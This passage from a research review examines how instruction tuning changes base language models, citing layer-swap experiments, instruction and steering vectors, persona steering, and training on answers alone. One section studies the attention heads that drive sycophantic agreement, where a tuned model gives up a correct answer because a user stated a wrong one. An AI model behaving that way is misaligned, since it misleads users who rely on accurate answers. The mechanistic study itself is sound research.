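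### A math fine-tune that works on base states

Some kinds of tuning do produce the pattern the control-only claim predicts. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's states and 3.28 when run on its own. The difference between these, an interaction of −0.15, is indistinguishable from zero, even though the late layers' effect is larger than the average in the five instruction-tuned pairs.

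Zhou compared OpenMath2 with other models built from the same base, using one set of 1,400 mixed prompts. The interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2 and 1.57 for Meta's instruct version of Llama. The Tulu project released its model after each stage of post-training, and the interaction grew from 0.46 after instruction tuning to 1.73 after preference tuning and 2.20 at the end. Zhou also trained the base model further on plain code or biomedical text. Both versions got better at predicting text in their field, but their interactions on the mixed prompts were about zero (−0.002 and 0.018). Further training therefore does not always make late layers depend on new early computation, and training a model to be an assistant seems to do so much more than the other kinds.

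The interaction shows that the base model's early layers already supply whatever OpenMath2's late layers need. It doesn't show that the math fine-tune only let the base model's existing mathematics reach the output, because the late layers may have learned to do new calculations on the states they receive.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar swap on arithmetic problems that require carrying a digit. It finds no simple sign that later layers work best with states from their own model. However, the swap was between an instruction-tuned model and the same model after further post-training, with no base model involved, and it covered only 15 pairs of problems.

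### Familiar instructions and meaningless codes

Released models differ in their data, training methods and much else, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment with two base models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to answer short problems in one of four ways: plainly, in the data formats JSON or XML, or with the answer spelled backwards. One group of models learned to do this from ordinary instructions, and the other from codes that meant nothing to the base model, such as "::DAX::", each of which always stood for the same format. Both groups had the same problems, target answers and amount of training, and both learned to give the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

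If a base model already recognizes a request for JSON, its early layers respond differently to "answer in JSON" than to "answer in XML". Training can then mainly change the later layers to act on that difference, and the tuned late layers should also work on the base model's states. Those states contain much less usable information about the meaning of a code such as "::DAX::". Some part of the network has to learn that the code means JSON, and if the early layers learn this, the late layers will depend on them. The interaction between early and late changes should therefore be larger for codes than for familiar instructions.

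Zhou trained each version three times with different random seeds, and the interaction was larger for codes in all six comparisons, as predicted. The prediction could have failed because a base model's hidden states also register which code is in the prompt, as they do for any token, so the late layers might have learned to translate the codes on their own.

| Base model | Seed | Familiar instructions | Codes | Difference |
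|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average difference was 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Qwen's interactions are small for familiar instructions and large for codes, as prior recognition predicts. Llama's results are harder to interpret because its interactions for familiar instructions are strongly negative, and two of the three for codes are negative too. A negative value means that the new late layers add more on base states than on tuned ones. This can happen if the tuned early layers already push so strongly towards the right format that the late layers have little left to add. In that case, training did change the early layers for familiar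 instructions, but the late layers could work without that change.

The size of the effect also depends on how Zhou measured it. The score compares the correct first token with the alternative the base model ranked highest, and Zhou at first chose that alternative separately for instructions and codes. The two alternatives matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so Zhou replaced them with a shared one before combining the results. When the score uses the correct token alone, the difference is still 4.13 for Llama but only 2.15 for Qwen, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 5.05, barely above zero at the low end.

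The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that what a base model already recognizes affects how tuning works, because only the way the prompt asked for the format differed. But base models have read enormous amounts of JSON and XML, and text that mentions them by name, so a base model could recognize these requests and still miss a subtler one.

### Early layers, later tokens

Tuning could change how early layers process the question and the start of the answer, which come after the input, while leaving the encoding of the input mostly unchanged. This would reconcile two results on position and depth that seem to conflict. Waldis and colleagues found that tuning hardly changes what a model encodes about its input, while Zhou found that tuned late layers depend heavily on tuned early ones. Both can be true because early layers process every token, including those after the input.

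*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found evidence for this by dividing the computation both ways at once. Six base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Tuning made the answers slightly worse. On average, it lowered d′ (the distance between the two groups in the model's answers, in standard deviations) by 0.34.

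For two of the models, developers had released a version after each stage of tuning, so Laubrock could trace the change to instruction tuning. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of another and found that the responsible weights were in the early layers. Laubrock then patched hidden states between versions at selected tokens. From the middle of the network onwards, patching the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change, but patching the states over the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the states over the text contributed to the change in one of the two models.

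The corpora for that experiment are not public, so Laubrock added a task that anyone can repeat, in which models judge whether a statement that may contain a negation is true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, base or tuned, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it. Tuning corrected those answers. This time, the weights responsible for the correction were in the middle layers. By mid-depth, the correction was again at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, the encoding of the statement also contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, and strongly in one.

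Negated statements closely fit the control-only claim, since the base model encodes the right answer but gives it only after tuning. Even so, tuning changed how the middle layers collect information about the statement at the question's tokens, rather than adjusting only the last few layers.

Tuning can also connect an encoding to the wrong output. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the tuning data. The model got better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages, but it ranked the two the wrong way round on chat messages. Laubrock's probe, trained on the base model's states for news texts, also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Tuning seems to have connected the answer to a direction that the base model already had, and that direction separated human and AI writing in opposite ways in news and chat.

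### Amplifying parts that already exist

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in more detail how tuning can strengthen an early part of the computation. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, they looked for the attention heads responsible for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. Each layer has several heads (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each head copies different information from earlier tokens to the current one.

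One experiment used multiple-choice science questions that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named another option. It replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the last token of the prompt, with that head's output from the run without the user's opinion. Effects range from 0 (no change) to 1 (original preference fully restored). Two groups of heads stood out. Late heads, from layer 17 onwards, retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Early heads bring in the user's opinion several layers earlier. Replacing the output of the four strongest early heads reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5%.

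The early and late groups of heads are both already present in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base and tuned versions. Tuning more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, but barely changed the average for the ten strongest late heads, which was 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the tuned one.

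This more than twofold increase is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the heads that are strongest in the tuned model favors heads that happened to gain from tuning. A line fitted across all the early heads gives an increase of about a third. The prompts also differed, because the tuned model still had its chat template. Chen and colleagues did replace "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models, since a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to. They made this comparison for only one pair of models.

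In the original invented example, tuning changed only the output weights. Here tuning leaves the late heads, which produce the answer, unchanged. It makes the early heads write the user's opinion into the hidden state more strongly, which gives the opinion more control over the output. This amplifies an existing mechanism, as in the example where tuning doubled one number in the hidden state. However, the mechanism here carries a claim in the prompt rather than a request, and heads that carry a stated answer forward would help a base model predict text because documents tend to repeat themselves.

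### Instruction vectors in base models

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked directly for the task itself in a base model, which none of these experiments does. Using OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they took the hidden state at the last token of an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They call this state an instruction vector. They then gave the model only the adjective, preceded by a meaningless filler token, and replaced the filler's hidden state with the stored one. If the state encodes the task, the model should now rank the antonym higher.

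The measure is the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The table shows the largest average improvement from patching one or two layers. The tuned models had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning.

| Task | 1B base | 1B tuned | 7B base | 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym of an adjective | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
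| Comparative form of an adjective | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical color of an animal | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whether an animal can fly | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

By this measure, the base models' instruction vectors are as effective as the tuned models'. The same adjective calls for a different answer under each instruction, so the patched state must contain information about the task. This is better evidence for the presence claim than the tool-calling results, where the topic of the request was enough to identify the right tool. It also shows that the encoding partly controls a base model's output.

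That control is weak in every model. An improvement of 0.10 roughly corresponds to the right answer moving from hundredth place to ninth. Tuned models also do better on another measure, the right answer's raw score. For the colors of animals, the best patch raised this score by 1.9 in the tuned 7B model, while even the best patch in the base model lowered it by 0.4. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on ranks, because a patch can raise the scores of all tokens without favoring the right one.

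Patching two layers at once often worked better than the single-layer results would suggest. When the 1B base model had to say whether an animal can fly, patching the best pair of layers improved the reciprocal rank by 0.17, while patching a single layer never improved it by more than 0.05. Intervening on one layer at a time can therefore underestimate how much an encoding influences a base model. The most effective layers also differed between the base models and their tuned versions, which suggests that tuning moves some of this information to other layers.

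Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base and tuned models build the same instruction vectors, but that these vectors select the later computation that carries out the task only after instruction tuning. When they traced the strongest attention links through the 1B models, different instructions used nearly the same heads in the first four layers and different heads later, which supports the idea that an instruction vector selects the later computation. Their claim that this requires tuning is harder to accept, because patching the vectors into base models improved the rank of the right answer about as much as in tuned models. A more cautious reading is that base models can already use an instruction vector to some extent, and that tuning makes its effect on the output stronger and more reliable.

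## Directions that exist in base models but barely affect their output

Steering is a stronger test than probing because it works only if the model's later layers respond to the added direction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base models respond to a patched instruction vector, but weakly. If post-training mainly makes existing encodings control the output, steering along one of them should have little effect in a base model and a large effect in its tuned version.

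*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) shows that probing can work at much earlier layers than steering in Gemma 2 2B base. In one task, the model had to continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". A small neural network trained on the hidden states predicted the next word 91% of the time at layer 5 of 26. The model's own output weights, applied directly to the hidden states, never predicted it before layer 18. Steering towards a particular answer had no measurable effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. The trained network's success at layer 5 doesn't prove that the model had already computed the answer, because the network may have learned part of the task itself, since "Wednesday" alone is enough to predict "Thursday".

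A model that doesn't respond to one steering vector may still respond to a better one. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares vectors that researchers extract from hidden states with vectors that they train to produce a behavior. Across nine behaviors and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17. When the goal was writing in French or like a pirate, only the trained vectors gave any improvement. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more reliable when the two groups of hidden states used to compute a vector are well separated, so a weak effect in a base model could also come from a poorly estimated direction.

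### An analogy vector in seven pairs of models

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared steering toward explanation by analogy in seven base models and their tuned versions. For example, a model explaining how two computers open a connection can describe the exchange of data packets or compare this to knocking on a door before speaking. Xu took 1,000 topics from questions on Reddit and used 600 to build the steering vector, 100 to choose the best layer and 300 for testing.

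Each topic appears in prompts such as "Explain [topic] using an analogy" and "Explain [topic] technically". At each layer, Xu took the mean activation at the last token of the analogy prompts and subtracted the corresponding mean for the literal prompts. Xu then steered the model with the resulting vector, at strengths between 0.5 and 2, while it responded to a literal prompt.

At high strength, the original vector made the tuned Gemma model repeat the word "imagine" up to 40 times in one answer. About 10% of the vector's length lay along the output direction for "Imagine", which raises that word's score. Xu removed this part:

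v_clean = v − (v·u)u

Here u is the output direction for "Imagine", scaled to length 1. Xu did the same for several related words, such as "think" and "like". The cleaned vector was only 1–5% shorter, and the repetitions fell to between three and six. Xu concludes that the rest of the vector mostly represents meaning, but this doesn't follow, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and the vector could represent that difference.

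A large tuned model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its analogy (A), its fluency (F) and whether it addressed the question (I). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/A + 1/F + 1/I)

One bad rating lowers this score a lot. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.67 but a harmonic mean of 2.14, so a model can't score well by filling its answer with fluent but irrelevant analogies.

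In the tuned Gemma 2 9B, steering by adding the analogy vector raised the overall score from 3.22 to 3.94 and the analogy rating from 2.74 to 3.53. Asking for an analogy in the prompt worked better, with an overall score of 4.54. Random vectors of the same length left the overall score at about 3.22. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy rating from 3.22 to 2.41. Fifteen human raters saw a larger difference than the AI judge did. Across answers from three tuned models, they rated the analogies at 1.32 without steering, 3.16 with steering and 3.80 when the prompt asked for an analogy.

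The vector therefore has a specific effect in a tuned model. The next table compares the steered scores of base and tuned models, each at its best layer. It also gives the cosine similarity between the two models' analogy vectors, first for the best-matching pair of layers and then for the same layer in both models.

| Model | Base score | Tuned score | Cosine, best-matching layers | Cosine, same layer |
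|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu interprets this as a difference of degree. The analogy direction is present in every base model, but in Gemma 2 it has almost no effect on the output, in Llama 3.1 it has some, and in Qwen 2.5 it already works nearly as well as after tuning. Xu suggests this is because Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining.

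### Inert, or unable to answer?

The claim that the direction is "present" in every base model is weaker than it sounds, because subtracting the average hidden states of two differently worded sets of prompts always gives some vector. Without a chat template, the last token might be "analogy" in one set and "technically" in the other, and any language model's hidden states would distinguish those. A more informative test would check whether the vector also separates differently worded requests for analogies from other requests.

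The Gemma base models' low scores are also hard to interpret because these models mostly don't answer the question. Their rating for addressing it was about 1.2 under every condition. Even with perfect ratings for analogy and fluency, their overall score could reach only 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) ≈ 2.43, far below the tuned models' 3.5 or more. If steering made a base model produce excellent analogies about something else, the score would still suggest that steering had almost no effect.

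Xu doesn't report what the Qwen base models score without steering, so the table doesn't show how much steering improved their scores. Qwen 2.5 14B base scored 3.05 with steering, but its tuned version scored 2.98 on the test prompts without steering. The base model could therefore score about 3.05 without steering too, in which case steering did very little. The near-tie between the base model's 3.05 and the tuned model's steered score of 3.14 is also unreliable, because the 3.14 comes from the 100 prompts used to choose a layer, and the tuned model reached 3.78 with steering on the test prompts.

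Xu adds a measure that doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a model's next-token probabilities with and without steering:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, the sum runs over all possible tokens x, and D is zero if steering changes nothing. D could still be large in a base model that can't answer questions, if the vector affected what the model wrote. In the Gemma 2 base models, D stayed at or below 0.018 at every layer, compared with peaks of 0.086–0.100 in the tuned versions. This is the study's best evidence that the vector has little influence on the base models' output.

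The divergence measure doesn't settle the matter, because Xu interprets low values as showing either no connection between the direction and the output or a complete one. The tuned Qwen 2.5 32B had a divergence of only 0.004 at its best layer, which Xu takes as a sign that the direction is already fully connected to the output. In the discussion, Xu also describes the divergence in Gemma base models as high, which contradicts the results. And each model receives its own vector at its original length, so a base model whose two sets of prompts produce similar hidden states gets a smaller push. Random vectors of matching length would have shown how much divergence to expect from a push of that size, but Xu ran that control only on the tuned Gemma 2 9B. Xu accepts that the results for the Gemma base models can't fully distinguish an inert direction from a general inability to answer.

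The cosines don't support the gradient much either. Qwen's high values are maximums over every pairing of a base layer with a tuned layer, which is 4,096 pairings for a 64-layer model. When both directions come from the same layer, Qwen's cosines (0.17–0.46) are mostly lower than Gemma's (0.31–0.55). Llama has the lowest maximum, although its base model scores higher than any Gemma base model. Llama's maximum of 0.30 is still far above chance, because two random directions in its 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

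### Prompts that a base model can continue

A fairer test gives a base model the kind of text it can continue. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) with OLMo 3 7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. Instead of asking an assistant for advice, their prompts describe a character called Alex and a situation, such as finding a neighbor's wallet. They had the model continue descriptions of an evil Alex and a harmless Alex, and kept only the coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets.

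Adding this vector raised an AI judge's rating of how evil the base model's text was from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100 on new, neutral prompts of the same kind, and from 1.3 to about 23 when the prompts were dialogues. This steering already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. Steering toward humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining, though it worked better in Apertus 8B, the second model tested.

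The base model's vectors also steered the tuned versions of OLMo 3. Even very early vectors did so, although their cosine with the final base vector was only about 0.3. Low cosines like those for Gemma and Llama in Xu's study therefore don't imply that two vectors have unrelated effects.

These base models clearly have directions that control their output, but those vectors come from text the model was already writing in character, whereas Xu's vector comes from the end of a request. A base model could respond strongly to a direction for writing like a villain and hardly at all to one that encodes what a user has just asked for.

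She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that steering began to work much later. In the Crystal model, steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could express anger when prompted before that. The researchers lightly tuned each checkpoint on dialogues first, so these weren't pure base models. They also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled theirs to the typical length of the hidden states, which changes considerably during pretraining. These differences in method may explain some of the difference in timing.

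### Vectors from tuned models in base models

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) steers two of the base models that Xu calls inert, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The instructions concern format, such as writing in JSON, in lower case or without commas. A program checks whether the text complies, and a text in lower case passes whatever it is about. A base model's failure to answer the question therefore matters much less than in Xu's study.

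For each instruction, they computed the difference in means between requests with and without it, at the last token, and scaled it to a vector u of length 1. To steer a new request with hidden state x, they added cu, where

c = z̄ − x·u

and z̄ is the average value of x·u for requests that do contain the instruction. After steering, (x + cu)·u = x·u + c = z̄. The state has then moved exactly as far along u as a written instruction would move it on average, so the researchers don't have to guess a strength.

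Adding the vectors raised compliance in four tuned models from around 10% to around 30% when the prompt contained no written instruction. Vectors from the tuned Gemma models also improved compliance in the base versions, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. In the 2B base model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. A brevity vector from the tuned 9B model shortened the base model's answers, and increasing its strength shortened them further.

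This transfer shows that vectors computed in a tuned model can change a base model's output in the intended way, so the base model's later layers can already turn them into formatted text. In the invented translation example, changing the number that records the request could not have affected the base model's output. Formatting in Gemma 2 is therefore a less extreme case, unless the vectors work simply by raising the scores of particular tokens, which is possible for some formats. In Phi-3, one of the tuned models, the JSON vector directly raised the scores of "{" and "json".

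In the transfer, the tuned model processed the instruction and the researchers copied the result into the base model, so the transfer doesn't prove that the base model recognizes the request. In the 2B model, the tuned vectors worked better than the base model's own, which suggests that tuning improves how the network computes the direction from a request. Xu concludes instead that tuning adjusts the output stage to use a direction that was already there. Zhou's layer swaps and the strengthened early attention heads that Chen and colleagues found both fit the first explanation better than Xu's. But the base model's own vectors may just be noisier, since Stolfo and colleagues point out that vectors may work less well when they come from requests the model fails to follow.

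Vectors trained on tuned models sometimes improve base models less than vectors trained on the base models themselves. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve mathematics in tuned models gave base models only 28–38% of the gain from base-trained vectors.

### Instruction data in pretraining

Even if Xu's measurements don't establish the gradient, instruction data in pretraining complicates every comparison between base and tuned models. If tuning seems to add little, the base model may have already learned some of the same behavior from that data.

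The evidence for such data varies between model families and is clearest for Qwen 2. In *Qwen2 Technical Report*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write that, as with earlier Qwen models, they included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining to improve instruction following. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) is less explicit. It lists synthetic text from the tuned model Qwen2-72B-Instruct and data from Qwen's specialized math and code models. Xu describes a late phase of pretraining on data of the kind used for instruction tuning, but the technical report's account of pretraining does not mention one.

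Xu describes the Gemma 2 base models as pure next-token predictors trained without instruction data. *Gemma 2* (2024) lists web documents, code and science articles as sources, but neither confirms nor rules out instruction data. Google also trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, where a model learns to match a larger model's next-token probabilities instead of just predicting the token that actually came next. Whatever the larger model had learned about instructions could have influenced them.

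Llama doesn't fit the explanation well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training phase with extra high-quality code and mathematics that excluded the training sets of common benchmarks. Xu lists both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as having no instruction data in pretraining, so this classification can't explain why Llama's base model scored higher than Gemma's. The only remaining evidence is the difference between Qwen and the other models, which any other peculiarity of Qwen's training could explain equally well.

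The problem is growing. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more mainstream models are being trained on instruction data before post-training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic data, which prepares a model to carry out long tasks with software tools.

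For a clean comparison, researchers need a base model whose training data they can search for instructions. Older web collections help because they predate chat assistants, although the web has always contained questions with answers. With models whose data and checkpoints are published, such as OLMo, researchers can also test a checkpoint from before the developers added any special data. For example, the evil vector that worked after 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining can't depend on anything added near the end.

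An even better comparison would vary only the instruction data, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* did. It trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, an older collection of web text. Partway through, it added instruction examples to one version's data, while a control version continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens. Steering both versions with the same method would isolate what the instruction data contributes.

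These models may be too small for a negative result to be strong evidence. In the Pythia family, which the midtraining study also used, Billa could steer only 5 of 23 concepts at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. A convincing test of Xu's explanation would need larger models trained in matched pairs, with unsteered scores and random-vector controls for the base models as well.

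## How little training or prompting makes a base model act on requests

Steering and patching change a base model's hidden states directly. A simpler test is to give the model a little training, or a few examples in its prompt, and see whether it starts doing what users ask. If a very small amount is enough, the model probably already understood requests, because a small dataset can hardly teach a network from scratch what "summarize" and "compare" mean.

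This argument has a gap, because a model can still learn from a small dataset. A thousand requests paired with good answers all show how answers depend on requests, and a model trained on most of the web may need only a few of these examples to learn the general rule. A better test is to train the model on answers without the requests.

### From a thousand examples to three

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 requests and answers, three-quarters of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. In 43% of comparisons on 300 new prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers, and 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Of those 50 prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format, so LIMA could have been imitating its training examples. But on 20 prompts with no related example,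 80% of the answers met the requirements.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a prompt instead of training. The prompt, called URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general guidance and three requests with carefully styled answers. AI judges rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. Mistral 7B base averaged 4.63 with this prompt, higher than the 4.44 of its official tuned version. Llama 2 7B base averaged 4.33, slightly lower than its tuned version's 4.47.

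They also had tuned models write answers and checked, at each token, what the base model would have written next. For Llama 2 7B, the base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and many of the differences were stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However". Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give a good reason to doubt that this kind of agreement shows tuning is superficial. A weak chess engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and it could still be very hard to work out which of its other moves to change, and how. The base model was also continuing the tuned model's own words, and the opening of an answer makes the rest much easier to predict.

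*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) corrected the URIAL result by testing nine base models with the URIAL prompt on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Each base model had a lower average score than its official tuned version. The gap was 0.09 for Llama 2 70B and 2.49 for GPT-4. On the second turn, GPT-4's base version scored 5.04 and its tuned version scored 9.03. URIAL's examples have only one turn, and adding a second raised the base Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

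The sampling settings also mattered a great deal. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a repetition penalty. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 base scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. So the three examples did less than it seemed, and the base model could already answer many requests when kept from repeating itself.

Zhao and colleagues then took the examples apart. These are first-turn scores with three examples in the prompt:

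| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 base | Llama 3.1 8B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Answers moved to the wrong requests | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Requests with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs. Mismatched pairs did worse than no examples, so the pairing does affect the models' output when the prompt includes it. With six examples instead of three, Llama scored 7.81 with pairs and 6.98 with answers alone, which suggests that complete pairs have some advantage.

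### Training on answers alone

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) applies the same idea to training, in a method called Response Tuning. Each training example leaves out the user's marker and the request, keeping only the marker for the assistant's turn and an answer. At test time, the model gets the full format, including requests, which it never saw during tuning.

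They tuned four base models on only the answers from three datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples), Dolly (15,000) and LIMA, and tuned a second set of models on the requests and answers together. Three students then rated answers to 805 requests as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The table shows the share of answers in the top two categories, averaged over the three datasets. It also shows how the models tuned on Alpaca did on InFoBench, which splits each request into separate requirements and counts how many the answer meets.

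| Model | Acceptable: base | Answers only | Pairs | Requirements met: base | Answers only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 84% | 90% | 21% | 60% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 93% | 97% | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 90% | 96% | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 91% | 97% | 28% | 74% | 79% |

Training without any requests isolates recognition much better than training on a small dataset such as LIMA's 1,000 pairs, which could have taught the model how to read a request. If the training contains no requests, the tuned model must have learned in pretraining whatever it does with a request at test time.

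The InFoBench scores matter most here because an answer can be on topic and still miss what the user asked for. One request was for five physics questions, each followed by its keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. Llama tuned on answers alone wrote suitable questions with keywords, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. The version tuned on pairs of requests and answers got both details right. Pairs therefore seem to teach precision, but most of the ability to meet requirements doesn't depend on them.

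The base models' scores of 1–6% probably make the change look bigger than it is, because An and colleagues always took the most probable token and had raters reject answers with significant repetition. Zhao and colleagues got far better results from a base model by penalizing repetition.

The training texts don't have to be answers. An and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite excerpts from 1,000 news articles in a friendly assistant's tone, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten excerpts. GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies to ordinary requests at 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for a version trained on LIMA's answers.

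### A general preference for answers

Hewitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers alone. An AI judge preferred this model to a version tuned on the full instruction-answer pairs 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of comparisons. Results for OLMo 7B were almost the same, 43.7% and 4.7%, even though its developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into its pretraining.

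Slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers begin by repeating the request, which puts those requests back into the training data. Removing these openings left OLMo's win rate at 43.3%.

To explain the result, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the answer to a request a higher probability than the answer to a different request. Llama 2 7B base did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% for the base model and 74.3% for the tuned one. So the base models ranked answers as well as the tuned ones, but they apparently gave even higher probability to texts that weren't answers.

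Suppose a base model is asked for a tiramisu recipe, and it gives a relative weight of 1,000 to a list of further recipe requests, 10 to a tiramisu recipe and 1 to advice about passwords. It will almost always write the list. If tuning then multiplies the weight of anything that looks like an answer by 1,000, whatever the request, the weights become 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000. The model now writes the tiramisu recipe 83% of the time, although tuning has taught it nothing about tiramisu or requests.

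This resembles Gemma 3 4B base, which often ranked the right tool above the others but wrote none of their names. In both cases, the base model's encoding of the request already affects its output by determining which answer is most probable. Tuning may then make answers more probable in general, rather than give the encoding more influence, which differs slightly from the control-only claim.

However, a model could pass the ranking test just by matching topics, because the wrong answer belongs to a random other request, usually on a different subject. The InFoBench results are better evidence that base models encode more than a request's topic.

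Hewitt and colleagues also tested the idea without training anything. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's next-token probabilities:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule slowly raises the probability of ending the answer, and another penalizes tokens the answer already contains. The third changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and the chat template's symbols less likely. With these rules, Llama 2 7B base won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10% and 16%.

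None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so whatever in the output fits the request must come from the base model. This is more direct evidence of the base model's ability than Response Tuning, which changes the weights. But 24.4% is far below 43.3%, and the researchers describe the answers as coherent rather than reliably good.

Training on one narrow task had a similar effect. Llama 2 7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics, and both models answered a question about US state names in ordinary prose. The exception was training on chess games, after which the model won only 2.1% because it answered almost everything with a chess game.

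### Refusals without the requests

A harder test is whether a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without being shown any. An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again leaving out the requests. With all 500 refusals, a model that learned only how common refusals are would refuse about a third of all requests, harmful or not.

The results below are for 500 refusals mixed with Alpaca answers. The first two columns are averages over four sets of harmful requests. The last two come from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that use similar words.

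| Model | Harmful, trained on pairs | Harmful, answers only | XSTest unsafe, answers only | XSTest safe, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 45% | 66% | 14% |
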